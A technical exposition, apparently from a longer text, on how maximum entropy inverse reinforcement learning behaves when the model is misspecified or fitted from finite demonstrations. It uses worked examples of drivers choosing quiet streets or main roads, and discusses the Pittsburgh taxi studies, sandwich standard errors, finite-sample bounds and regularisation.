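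When several demonstrators have the same fitted policy, the gap between demonstrator and policy is largest for the one whose behaviour is most regular. Four drivers who average 1.4 quiet stretches per trip are an example.

| Driver | Entropy | Entropy gap | Trips with a change of road | Variance of quiet stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted policy itself | 1.222 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Driver A | 1.089 | 0.133 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
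| QQ with probability 0.4, QM with 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.549 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| QQ with probability 0.7, MM with 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.84 |

### Missing history and missing features

Two shortcomings can open the gap. The state may omit something that influences the demonstrator, or the features may be too few to reproduce the demonstrator's average behaviour in each state. To separate them, let $\bar\pi(a\mid s)$ be the fraction of the demonstrator's visits to state $s$ that lead to action $a$, whatever came before. No predictor that sees only the current state can do better than $\bar\pi$. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm splits the gap in two:

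$$D(p_E\,\|\,p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}) = \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid h_t)}{\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]}_{\text{missing history}} + \underbrace{\sum_s N(s)\,D\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid s)\big)}_{\text{missing features}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the full history up to the choice at step $t$, including the current state, and $N(s)$ is the demonstrator's average number of visits to $s$ per trajectory. If the fitted policy depends on the time left, the state must include it. Neither part can be negative. The first is the information, in nats, that the history adds about the next action once we know the state. The second is the mismatch between the demonstrator's average action probabilities and the fitted ones.

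Driver A's 0.133 nats can fall entirely into either part. If the state records only which stretch comes next, driver A takes the quiet street on 0.7 of the visits to each state, exactly like the fitted policy. The second part is then zero, and all of the gap is missing history: knowing the first road would lower the average surprise at the second choice from 0.611 nats to 0.478. If the state also records the first road, the history adds nothing more. Now the average probabilities on the second stretch are 6/7 after a quiet street and 1/3 after a main road, while the fitted policy has 0.7 in both cases, and the mismatch is

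$$0.7\,(0.068) + 0.3\,(0.285) = 0.133.$$

Recording the first road does not change the fitted policy, because the feature does not use that information. But it lets the analyst add a feature that equals 1 when the driver stays on the same kind of road. Weights of 0.549 per quiet stretch and 1.242 for staying then reproduce driver A exactly. Enough features can bring the second part of the loss to zero or arbitrarily close to it, because an unrestricted reward can equal $\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$, which has $\bar\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy. No reward on the same states can bring the total loss below the first part.

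The policy fitted to driver C, who crosses the railway line twice, can have both kinds of loss. If the state records only which crossing comes next, the total loss is 0.187 nats. Of this, 0.139 nats comes from missing history, because driver C reacts to the result of the first crossing and the state omits it. The other 0.048 nats comes from using one feature for both crossings, and separate features would remove it.

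Ordinary reinforcement learning usually handles missing history by adding it to the state, for example as a flag that records whether a robot has touched a red tile. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out that an analyst who does not yet know the reward cannot know which history the state needs. Adding all of it makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia keep the growth at most linear by allowing only rewards for a yes-or-no property of the whole trajectory, such as "after a blue tile, touch a brown tile before a yellow one".

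Fitting a property of this kind can leave a smaller gap than fitting a count. Suppose the only feature for driver A is "stays on one kind of road", which has a frequency of 0.8. The fit then gives QQ and MM probability 0.4 each and QM and MQ 0.1 each. The gap is 0.105 nats, compared with 0.133 when the feature is the number of quiet stretches. However, the fitted average number of quiet stretches is 1.0 instead of 1.4.

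### Correlation and spread

Driver A's two choices are correlated, with a quiet street more likely after another quiet street. The fitted policy matches the average number of quiet stretches but makes the two choices independent, which lowers the variance of that number from 0.64 to 0.42. Driver A takes no quiet streets on 20% of trips, compared with only 9% under the fitted policy.

The fit can also exaggerate the spread in the number of quiet stretches per trip. A driver who takes QQ with probability 0.4 and QM with probability 0.6 has either one or two quiet stretches, with a variance of 0.24. The first stretch is always quiet, so the two choices are uncorrelated, but the probability of choosing quiet is 1 on the first stretch and 0.4 on the second. The fitted policy uses 0.7 for both, which raises the variance to 0.42.

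On longer trips the error can become much larger. For example, a driver might cover twenty stretches and decide once, at the start, whether to take only quiet streets (probability 0.7) or only main roads (probability 0.3). This driver averages 14 quiet stretches but never has exactly 14. The fitted policy chooses afresh at every stretch and has between 10 and 18 quiet ones on more than 97% of trips. Its variance is 4.2, compared with the driver's 84, and the error is 11.6 nats. The policy still gives an analyst the correct average mileage, but it puts the probability of a trip entirely on main roads near zero, when the true probability is 0.3.

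### Prohibitions

The driver who takes QQ with probability 0.7 and MM with probability 0.3 never changes roads, perhaps because he drives a lorry whose permit covers only one kind of road per trip. The fitted policy is the same as for driver A, so it makes a forbidden change on 42% of trips.

A trajectory that the demonstrator never produces affects the forward KL only indirectly, because the probability spent on it is missing elsewhere. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability that the fitted policy gives to trajectories the demonstrator never produces. Merging all the other trajectories into a single event cannot raise the divergence, and what remains after merging is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. Hence

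$$\varepsilon \le 1 - e^{-D}.$$

The lorry's gap of 0.611 nats gives a bound of 0.457, and the actual probability is 0.42. Even a gap of 0.01 nats allows a violation on 1% of trips.

A feature that counts changes of road would make them rarer but would not eliminate them. The required average is zero, the lowest possible value, and no finite weight produces that average. If the analyst stops at a penalty of 5 per change and matches the 1.4 quiet stretches, the fitted policy still changes roads on 0.6% of trips. Over a hundred trips, the probability of at least one forbidden change is 46%.

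Some methods learn prohibitions directly. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) distinguish forbidden states from low-reward states among those a demonstrator never visits, and note that inverse reinforcement learning treats both alike. Their method assumes the task reward is known and learns an additional cost, a sum of features with non-negative weights. This suits cases where only the demonstrator's rules are unknown. However, both difficulties of the lorry example remain. The cost cannot represent a rule about road changes if no feature records them, though an extended version of the method learns its features with a neural network. The method's policy also has the same exponential form as a soft-optimal one, so the forbidden action keeps a positive probability under any finite cost.

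### Determinism

A driver who always takes QM is perfectly predictable. QM has one quiet stretch out of two, the same as the average for a driver who tosses a coin at every stretch. So the fitted weight is zero, all four routes get probability 1/4, and the gap is $\log 4 = 1.386$ nats, the largest that any driver can have with this feature.

Large weights can approximate a deterministic driver, such as one who always takes QQ, only if some weights make that driver's behaviour the only optimal one. With a single weight per quiet stretch, a positive value favours QQ and a negative value favours MM, but no value favours QM. If the two stretches had separate features, a large positive weight on the first and a large negative weight on the second would approximate a driver who always takes QM.

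A deterministic demonstrator can also look random when the state omits history. Suppose a driver looking for a parking space circles the block exactly twice and then gives up. The state is the junction where the driver either turns back round the block or leaves, and it doesn't record how many circuits the driver has made. The feature counts circuits. The fitted policy makes another circuit with probability 2/3 each time it reaches the junction, which gives the correct average of two. But it leaves at once a third of the time and makes five circuits or more 13% of the time. The gap is 1.91 nats, all of it due to missing history, because the driver also turns back on two of every three visits to the junction.

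The entropy gap does not measure determinism that depends on facts the analyst has not recorded. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers follow a deterministic optimal policy and that their trips look random only because an observer does not see all the rewards. It derives maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case of this model, which it applies to trajectory data from a large Brazilian city.

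Driver A could be such a driver. Suppose driver A listens to a traffic report before every trip and follows it exactly. The recorded routes and the gap of 0.133 nats stay the same. If the analyst later adds the reports to the state, driver A's entropy drops to zero. As long as the feature still counts only quiet stretches, the fitted policy does not change, and its gap rises to 1.222 nats. A small gap therefore means the fit is good relative to what the analyst has recorded, and the same policy can have a much larger gap when the records improve.

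### Mixed populations

Driver A's trips could have come from fifteen different drivers. The effect of pooling is easier to see in a symmetric population, where half the drivers take the quiet street with probability 0.947 on each stretch and the other half with probability 0.053, always independently. The pooled trips are QQ and MM with probability 0.45 each, and QM and MQ with probability 0.05 each. The linear model fits each group perfectly on its own, with a weight of 2.89 for the first and −2.89 for the second. The weight fitted to the pooled trips is zero, which describes a driver who is indifferent to quiet streets and changes roads on half of all trips. No driver in the population is indifferent, and only 10% of the real trips include a change.

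The pooled record diverges from the fitted policy by 0.368 nats, which understates how badly the fit describes the individual drivers. Each driver, in either group, diverges from it by 0.973 nats. The difference of 0.605 nats is the information a single trip carries about its driver's group. For any mixture, the members' average divergence from the fit equals the pooled record's divergence plus the information a trajectory carries about its source.

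A single driver who likes consistency could have produced the same data. A bonus of 2.20 for staying on the same kind of road, with no preference between the two kinds, gives the probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Anonymous trips can't distinguish the two explanations, however many are collected. Trips labelled by driver could, because members of the first group take MM on only 0.3% of their trips. Roadworks that closed the main road on the first stretch could also distinguish them, because the consistent driver would then take the quiet street on the second stretch with probability 0.9, while the mixed population would do so half the time.

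Giving each driver a separate temperature, as the standard model for several demonstrators does, helps little here, even if the analyst knows who belongs to which group. A positive temperature rescales a weight without changing its sign, so the best such fit describes one group exactly and the other as choosing uniformly at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves a related failure for a maximum entropy estimator whose temperatures the analyst sets from each demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality. For some data sets, the ideal behaviour falls short of optimal by at least a fixed amount under every reward this estimator returns, while the paper's bound on the error of its own method is arbitrarily small. These are constructed cases, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

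Real drivers have different preferences, which causes trouble when one reward is fitted to all of them. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) surveyed 21 students who drove regularly. The students chose among seven routes between the start and destination they knew best, and no more than eight favoured the same route in any of the situations described, which included rush hour, midnight and fresh snow. Fifteen students changed their choice with the situation. Nine disliked driving through unfamiliar areas, eight liked it and four did not care. A single weight for unfamiliar areas, fitted to the whole group, could come out near zero, which would be right only for the four who did not care. The survey records stated preferences, which may differ from what people do on the road.

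### Taxi routes

The studies of Pittsburgh taxi drivers compare maximum entropy models with real behaviour on a large scale, but they were not designed to isolate misspecification. In the first study, Ziebart and colleagues divided the GPS data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The model's most probable route covered at least 90% of the actual route on 53% of the test trips, compared with 43% for the route with the shortest expected travel time.

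The fitted policy misses the other 47% of trips, but not all of those errors come from the misfit. Even someone who knew driver A's exact probabilities and always predicted QQ would be wrong on 40% of trips.

Log-probabilities come closer to measuring what the fitted policy loses. The average log-probability of a trip was −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under the rival model, in which drivers choose at each junction by the best route still available. The drivers' own entropy cancels when we subtract, so the maximum entropy model was about 1.06 nats per trip closer to the drivers. But Ziebart and colleagues did not estimate that entropy, so the 6.85 nats could be almost entirely variety in the drivers' routes or almost entirely misfit. The number is also harder to use because they fitted the model within a limited class of reasonably good routes, and because the log-probabilities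 come from the training trips according to the text but from the withheld trips according to the table's caption.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* comes closer to isolating how much the fitted policy loses when features are missing. It uses the same taxi data with more features, including one for each road segment. Ziebart and colleagues compared a version of the model that has no information about context with one that adds the time of day, the day of the week and live reports of accidents, congestion and closures. They tested both on 55,725 decisions at junctions, with the destination known.

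| Model | Correct turns | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Best model using only the roads just driven | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Maximum entropy without context | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Maximum entropy with context | 93.2% | −0.201 |

Context lowers the average surprise by 0.039 nats per turn, or about 1.2 nats over thirty turns. No model's expected surprise can be below the drivers' own entropy, so the version without context must be at least this far from the drivers, apart from chance variation in the test. A little of this gap may come from imprecise weights. The distance between the version with context and the drivers is unknown.

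Missing history is harder to measure because long histories rarely repeat, which makes estimates based on them poor. With unlimited data, a longer history could never make predictions worse. In the experiment, though, the average log-probability of the model that uses only the roads just driven fell from −0.322 with one previous road segment to −0.356 with a hundred, even though the model switched to a shorter history when the long one had no match. An analyst who adds history and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the drivers ignore it.

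The predicted routes also improved between the two studies, sharing 78.8% of the distance with the actual route in the first and 82.6% in the second. But the first study trained on 20% of the trips and the second on 80%, so richer features are only one possible cause.

### Linear fits to nonlinear rewards

Simulations allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows the true reward. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun tested linear maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects at random positions. The reward is positive in cells within 3 steps of the first colour and 2 steps of the second, negative near the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. The features record the distance to the nearest object of each colour.

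No weighted sum of such features can express this reward, because the weight on nearness to the second colour would have to be both zero and positive. Moving close to the second colour does not change the reward when the first colour is far away, but turns it from negative to positive when the first colour is near.

Levine and colleagues generated the demonstrations by sampling from the soft-optimal policy of the true reward, so the demonstrators had exactly the randomness that the model assumes. The linear restriction was therefore the only misspecification, and the only other source of error was the finite number of demonstrations, which ranged from 4 to 128. They compared the linear model with one that represents the reward by a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model for unknown functions. With 16 or more demonstrations, the flexible model consistently found rewards that produced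 behaviour as good as the true reward did. The linear model improved with more data but remained worse.

The shortfall of the linear model without a sparsity penalty comes partly from fitting noise, not only from the lack of a linear reward that fits. With two colours, the version with yes-or-no features has 128 of them, most of them irrelevant, and adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero improved the linear model's results. The score measures the true reward lost by a policy that maximises the learned reward, not the entropy gap, and the guarantees of feature matching don't cover that policy. Levine and colleagues say they chose the tasks to be difficult for linear rewards, and expect the linear model to perform comparably when good features are available.

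*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeated the Objectworld test with a neural network as the flexible model and added a harder task, Binaryworld. Every cell is randomly blue or red, and each cell's nine features give the colours in the three-by-three block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If both colours are equally likely and the positive and negative rewards are the same size, the best weighted sum of the features slightly favours red and explains only about 5% of the variance of the reward.

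The network reconstructed the Binaryworld reward with high accuracy and outperformed the earlier methods, including the linear one. The demonstrations also introduced a second kind of misspecification. They came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions, so serious mistakes were as likely as harmless ones, whereas a soft-optimal policy makes serious mistakes less often. The network succeeded with the same demonstrations, which suggests that the linear reward was the main reason the linear model failed.

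## Fitting from a finite number of demonstrations

So far the analyst has known the demonstrator's exact feature expectations. In practice the analyst has $n$ recorded trajectories and matches their averages,

$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(\tau_i).$$

A hundred trips by driver A might average 1.46 quiet stretches instead of 1.4. The fitted driver then takes the quiet street with probability 0.73, and the fitted weight $\hat\theta$ is 0.99 instead of 0.847.

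The Pythagorean identity separates the cost of this error from the cost of the wrong model. With $p^*$ for the projection,

$$D(p_E\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}) = D(p_E\,\|\,p^*) + D(p^*\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}).$$

For the hundred trips, this gives $0.137 = 0.133 + 0.004$, where $0.133$ is the entropy gap and $0.004$ is the excess. Collecting more trajectories shrinks the excess but doesn't change the entropy gap.

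### Convergence to the best-fitting weights

If some weights reproduce the demonstrator, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to them as the number of demonstrations grows. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that when the model is wrong, the estimate still converges, to the parameter with the smallest forward KL divergence from the truth. Here, that means the weights that best fit the demonstrator in forward KL.

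White's theory covers many forms of likelihood and requires technical conditions. A shorter argument works when outcomes are deterministic and there are finitely many features. The sample averages of the features converge to the demonstrator's feature expectations by the law of large numbers. The fitted policy depends continuously on those averages, so it converges to the projection.

White also warned that the limit may not be the quantity the analyst cares about. For the case where that quantity is an average, Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a likelihood from the wrong family to estimate it consistently. Exponential families meet this condition, so the fitted average number of quiet stretches converges to driver A's true average of 1.4, whatever other habits the model ignores. This result doesn't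 establish whether the limiting weight of 0.847 describes anything driver A wants.

The statistician Robert Berk had proved a Bayesian counterpart in 1966. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with each trajectory. Under misspecification, the updated distribution, called the posterior, concentrates on the weights with the smallest forward KL, as long as the prior does not exclude them. If several weights produce the same closest policy, the data cannot distinguish them, so the prior still determines how the posterior is divided among them.

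### Standard errors when the model is wrong

The posterior piles up in the right place but can have the wrong width. To see why, compare the two matching conditions, $\mu(\hat\theta) = \hat\mu$ for the sample and $\mu(\theta^*) = \mu_E$ for unlimited data. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the dual at the best-fitting weights. It gives the rate at which the model's feature expectations change with the weights, so for small errors

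$$H\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \approx \hat\mu - \mu_E.$$

The right-hand side has covariance $\Sigma_E/n$, where $\Sigma_E$ is the covariance of the feature totals over the demonstrator's trajectories. Solving for the weights gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\,H^{-1}\,\Sigma_E\,H^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because $\Sigma_E$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. When outcomes are certain and the model is correct, $\Sigma_E$ equals $H$ and the formula simplifies to $H^{-1}/n$, which standard software reports for a likelihood fit.

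For driver A, $H$ is the variance of the number of quiet stretches under the fitted policy, 0.42, while $\Sigma_E$ is the variance over driver A's own trips, 0.64. With 100 trajectories the correct standard error of the weight is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.64/100}}{0.42} = 0.190,$$

and an analyst who assumes that the model is true gets $1/\sqrt{0.42\cdot 100} = 0.154$. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, then contains the best-fitting weight only about 89% of the time. A Bayesian posterior has the same fault, because its width comes from $H$ alone.

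The error can also go the other way. All the drivers below have the same best-fitting weight of 0.847.

| Driver | Variance of quiet stretches | Correct standard error, 100 trips | True coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted policy itself | 0.42 | 0.154 | 95% |
| Driver A | 0.64 | 0.190 | 89% |
| QQ with probability 0.4, QM with 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.117 | 99% |
| QQ with probability 0.7, MM with 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.218 | 83% |

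On long trips the discrepancy can be much larger. For the driver who decides once whether to take twenty quiet streets or twenty main roads, the number of quiet streets per trip has a variance of 84, compared with 4.2 under the fitted policy. The usual confidence interval for that driver's weight is therefore too narrow by a factor of 4.5 and covers the best-fitting weight only about a third of the time.

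White concluded that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification and gave robust replacements. He also used the discrepancy to test the model. If the model is right, $\Sigma_E$ and $H$ agree, so a clear difference between their estimates is evidence against it. With 100 trips by driver A, the sample variance and the model's variance differ by about 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.045. The test therefore detects a misfit that comparing the fitted policy's entropy with its average surprise cannot. It still misses some misfits. A driver who takes QQ with probability 0.49, QM with 0.42 and MM with 0.09 has exactly the mean and variance of the fitted policy but diverges from it by 0.291 nats.

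All these standard errors assume independent trajectories. Suppose driver A is again the pooled record of two kinds of driver, now drawn from a large population, and the analyst records ten trips from each of ten people. Each person's trips resemble one another, so the standard error of the weight is 0.51, compared with 0.190 for 100 independent trips.

### A bound for finite samples

Sandwich formulas describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove bounds that hold at a given $n$. Their theorem assumes $n$ independent trajectories, bounded features, weights no longer than some fixed length, and an $H$ with no flat directions, so that different weights always produce different behaviour. It doesn't assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for any reward in the span. Nor does it require the demonstrations to cover every state, because the fit uses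 only the feature totals. (Their framework lets the demonstrator respond only to the current state, so for driver A the state has to include the first road.)

The central quantity is the effective dimension,

$$d_* = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_E H^{-1}\big).$$

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so with one feature $d_*$ is a ratio of two numbers. When the model is correct, outcomes are certain, and the temperature is 1, $d_*$ equals the number of weights. For driver A it is $0.64/0.42 = 1.52$, so estimating this one weight takes as much data as estimating about one and a half weights of a correct model. The effective dimension is 0.57 for the driver who takes QQ or QM and 20 for the driver who decides once for twenty stretches.

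At temperature 1, the classical theory gives an expected excess of about

$$\frac{d_*}{2n}.$$

With 100 trajectories, the excess for driver A is 0.008 nats, compared with a floor of 0.133. With 10,000, the excess falls below 0.0001, but the total falls only from 0.140 to 0.133.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, once $n$ is large enough, the excess is at most a constant times $d_*/n$ with high probability, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks like $1/n^2$. The same bound holds for the squared error of the weights, measured by $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning gave rates of $1/\sqrt n$, at which a hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

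The proof shows why misspecification does no harm to the rate. With a finite sample, the method minimises $\hat g(\theta) = J(\theta) - \theta\cdot\hat\mu$ instead of $g(\theta) = J(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_E$. The function $J$ depends on the environment and the features, and the demonstrator enters only through the averages. Subtracting one objective from the other therefore leaves a term that is linear in the weights. Since $\hat\theta$ does at least as well as $\theta^*$ on the sample objective,

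$$g(\hat\theta) - g(\theta^*) \le (\hat\theta - \theta^*)\cdot(\hat\mu - \mu_E).$$

The left-hand side is the excess at temperature 1, and the right-hand side is a product of two errors. The error in the averages shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for any demonstrator with bounded features. The error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the averages, provided that $J$ stays curved near the best-fitting weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour establish this by showing that the third derivative of $J$ is bounded by a multiple of the second, so the curvature cannot vanish suddenly. The product is therefore of order $1/n$. The argument does not depend on whether $g(\theta^*)$ corresponds to a divergence of zero.

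The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales with the number of trajectories, but its constants make it a poor guide to how many trips an analyst should record. With the constants in the proof, the "large enough" sample for driver A is about 4,300 trajectories at 95% confidence. A second version of the theorem holds for every $n$. If the analyst restricts driver A's weight to lie between −1 and 1, this version guarantees an excess of at most 5.1 nats at 100 trajectories, which is uninformative because no weight in that range has an excess above 0.81 nats. At 10,000 trajectories the guarantee is 0.018 nats, about sixty times the value from large-sample theory at the same confidence level.

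Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can improve on this rate when outcomes are certain and the model is right. Every estimator has a squared weight error of at least order $d/n$ for some demonstrators, where $d$ is the number of weights.

### Lucky transitions

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood and feature matching give the same policy. With a finite sample and random outcomes they generally do not. Averaging the formula for the surprise at a trajectory's actions over the sample gives

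$$-\frac1n\sum_i\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i) = J(\theta) - \theta\cdot\hat\mu + \frac1n\sum_i L_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Maximum likelihood minimises the left-hand side. Feature matching minimises the right-hand side without its last term, the average transition luck, which is rarely zero in a finite sample.

Suppose, for example, that Driver B, who takes the shortcut over the railway line with probability 0.8, uses it on eight of ten recorded trips. The likelihood depends only on the driver's choices, so maximizing it always gives a risk probability of 0.8 and a weight of 2.77. The result of feature matching also depends on how often the barrier happened to be open.

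| Open barriers in eight risks | Average score | Risk probability from feature matching | Weight from feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1, in the limit | grows without limit |
| 6 | 0.6 | none | grows without limit |

Only feature matching reproduces the sample averages exactly, including their sampling error. It fails in the last row because no policy averages more than 0.5. An average score of 0.5 or more occurs in 37% of samples of ten trips by driver B, and in about 3% of samples of a hundred trips.

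Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, split the sample likelihood in the same way. They treat the luck term as an error caused by having seen too few transitions, and argue that the objective without it, the feature-matching objective, is the more accurate approximation. They prove that this objective lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of its limit. But that bound doesn't compare the objective with the likelihood, and for driver B, at the weight of 2.77, the objective has six times the likelihood's variance across samples. Removing the luck term raises the variance because the term, though itself noise, cancels other noise from the same source in the average score.

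Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also rank likelihood above feature matching for every demonstrator that the model fits. At temperature 1, likelihood then has an effective dimension equal to the number of weights, while the environment's randomness adds to the effective dimension of feature matching. For driver B, the effective dimension is 1 for likelihood and 6 for feature matching. With 100 trajectories, the large-sample standard error of the weight is 0.50 from likelihood and 1.22 from feature matching. They don't extend the ranking to misspecified demonstrators, but it holds for driver C, whose second choice at the railway depends on the first result. Driver C's effective dimensions are 1.1 for likelihood and 5.4 for feature matching, so feature matching needs almost five times as many trajectories for the same expected excess.

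The advantage of feature matching is computational, since its objective is convex for every sample. The likelihood objective may not be convex because it includes the luck term, which is a difference of state values. Each value is a convex function of the weights, but a difference of convex functions need not be convex.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two choices and one recorded trajectory. At the first choice, action $a$ leads to junction $y$, while action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second, action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ at junction $x$ and $\theta_y$ at junction $y$, and $b$ earns nothing. The recorded agent chose $b$, arrived at $y$ and chose $a$. The surprise at these actions is 1.29 nats for $(\theta_x,\theta_y) = (2, 4)$ and 1.48 for $(-4, 2)$, but 1.64 at the midpoint $(-1, 3)$. The surprise is therefore not convex in the weights, because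 a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. A search that steadily lowers the surprise is thus not guaranteed to find the weights that make the recorded actions most likely.

The problem also occurs in real data, not just in extreme samples such as a single trajectory. Zeng and colleagues report that the undiscounted likelihood is non-concave for part of the data from a founding study of dynamic choice in econometrics. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, nobody knows whether any method can combine the accuracy of likelihood estimation with reliable computation when outcomes are random.

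The analyst can partly avoid this dilemma by computing the required averages with the known transition probabilities, which, as Ziebart and colleagues note, makes them always achievable. For driver B, the analyst would estimate the risk probability as 0.8 from the ten trips and calculate an average score of 0.4, regardless of what happened at the barrier. With several steps, however, this requires estimating the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state that matters. In a road network with hundreds of thousands of states, most of those estimates would rest on very few visits or none.

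The problem is easier when only the starting state is random. The likelihood then equals the feature-matching objective, with the recorded starting states in place of their true distribution, and it is convex.

### Weights that grow without limit

Feature matching can fail to produce finite weights even when outcomes are certain. Five trips by driver A are all QQ with probability $0.6^5 = 0.078$. The sample average is then 2 quiet stretches, the highest possible value, and only a driver who never takes the main road achieves it. Under a weight of $\theta$, the average log-probability of the five trips is

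$$2\theta - 2\log(1+e^\theta) = -2\log(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

This rises towards zero as the weight grows and never reaches it, so no weight is the most likely one.

A program will still return a number, but that number depends on when the program stops. If each step changes the weight by the full difference between sample and model, the weight is about 5.3 after 100 steps and 9.9 after 10,000. The larger weight comes from running more steps and does not indicate a stronger preference for quiet streets.

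The weights diverge, but the trajectory distributions converge to one that always produces QQ. Adding all such limits to a family gives its closure. In the road example, the closure adds two distributions, one for a driver who always takes QQ and one for a driver who always takes MM. When outcomes are certain, the closure contains a maximum likelihood fit for every sample.

With several features, some weights may diverge while others converge. Suppose the two stretches have separate features, and four of ten trips are QQ and six are QM. The first stretch is always quiet, so its weight grows without limit. The second stretch is quiet on 40% of trips, so its weight converges to $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$. The limiting distribution gives QQ probability 0.4 and QM probability 0.6, so all of its probability falls on trajectories that start with Q. It has the highest entropy of any distribution that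 matches the feature averages.

The forward KL from driver A to the limit for the five trips is infinite, because driver A does not always take QQ. Any finite sample can consist entirely of QQ trips, so without a bound on the weights the expected excess is infinite at every $n$. $d_*/2n$ is meaningful because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the weights. With 100 trips the bound hardly matters for driver A, since the probability that all are QQ is below $10^{-22}$.

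Rare features make divergence much more likely. If each of a demonstrator's trips independently has a 1% chance of using a particular road, a sample of 100 trips has a 37% chance of never including it. The sample average for that road is then zero, the lowest possible value, so its weight falls without limit. The probability that the fitted policy uses the road approaches zero, even though the demonstrator sometimes uses it. A model with a separate weight for each road segment, like the later Pittsburgh taxi model, can have many such weights.

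### Tolerances, penalties and bounded weights

The sample averages are only estimates, so there is little reason to match them exactly. One remedy is the small tolerance that Ziebart and colleagues allow in the matching. They also point to an analysis by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire from 2006 that connects such tolerances to penalties on the weights. The relaxed problem is

$$\max_\pi\; H_c(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\mu_i(\pi) - \hat\mu_i| \le \varepsilon_i \;\text{ for every feature } i.$$

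Each tolerance amounts to two inequalities, one for each side, and each inequality has a multiplier that cannot be negative. The weight $\theta_i$ is the difference between the two multipliers. Since the average cannot lie at both ends of the interval at once, at least one multiplier is zero. The tolerance then contributes $\varepsilon_i|\theta_i|$ to the dual, which becomes

$$J(\theta) - \theta\cdot\hat\mu + \sum_i \varepsilon_i|\theta_i|.$$

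The fitted policy moves each average towards the sample value but stops at the edge of the tolerance. If the policy given by the other weights alone already meets the tolerance for a feature, that feature's weight is exactly zero, so the method discards features for which the data give too little evidence.

With a tolerance of 0.07 and a sample average of 1.4, the fitted driver averages 1.33 quiet stretches, with a weight of 0.69. If all five trips are QQ, the same tolerance gives a fitted average of 1.93 and a weight of 3.32. The tolerance must be wide enough to include averages that random policies can reach. If driver B's average score is 0.6, a tolerance of 0.07 is too small, because 0.53 is still impossible. A tolerance of 0.15 lowers the required score to 0.45, which gives a weight of 4.39.

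A squared penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ gives finite weights in every case, because it grows faster than the linear term $\theta\cdot\hat\mu$ can fall. At the minimum,

$$\hat\mu - \mu(\theta) = 2\lambda\theta.$$

The mismatch in each average is proportional to its weight, so the fit is least close for the strongest preferences. For driver A with $\lambda = 0.05$ and a sample average of 1.4, the condition is $1.4 - 2p = 0.1\,\theta$. This gives a weight of about 0.69 and an average of 1.33, almost the same as with the tolerance of 0.07. For driver B's impossible average of 0.6, the same penalty gives a weight of 2.23 and a risk probability of 0.75.

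The third option is to bound the weights directly. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) requires the absolute values of all weights to add up to at most 1. If the best-fitting weights lie within the bound, the fit is unchanged; otherwise, the fit stops at the boundary, where the averages no longer match.

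The following table shows the result of applying each method to driver A, first with the correct average of 1.4 and then with five trips that are all QQ. The last column gives the divergence of driver A from the policy fitted to the five trips.

| Method | Weight and average, from 1.4 | Weight and average, from five QQ | KL from driver A after five QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.847, 1.40 | no finite weight, 2 | infinite |
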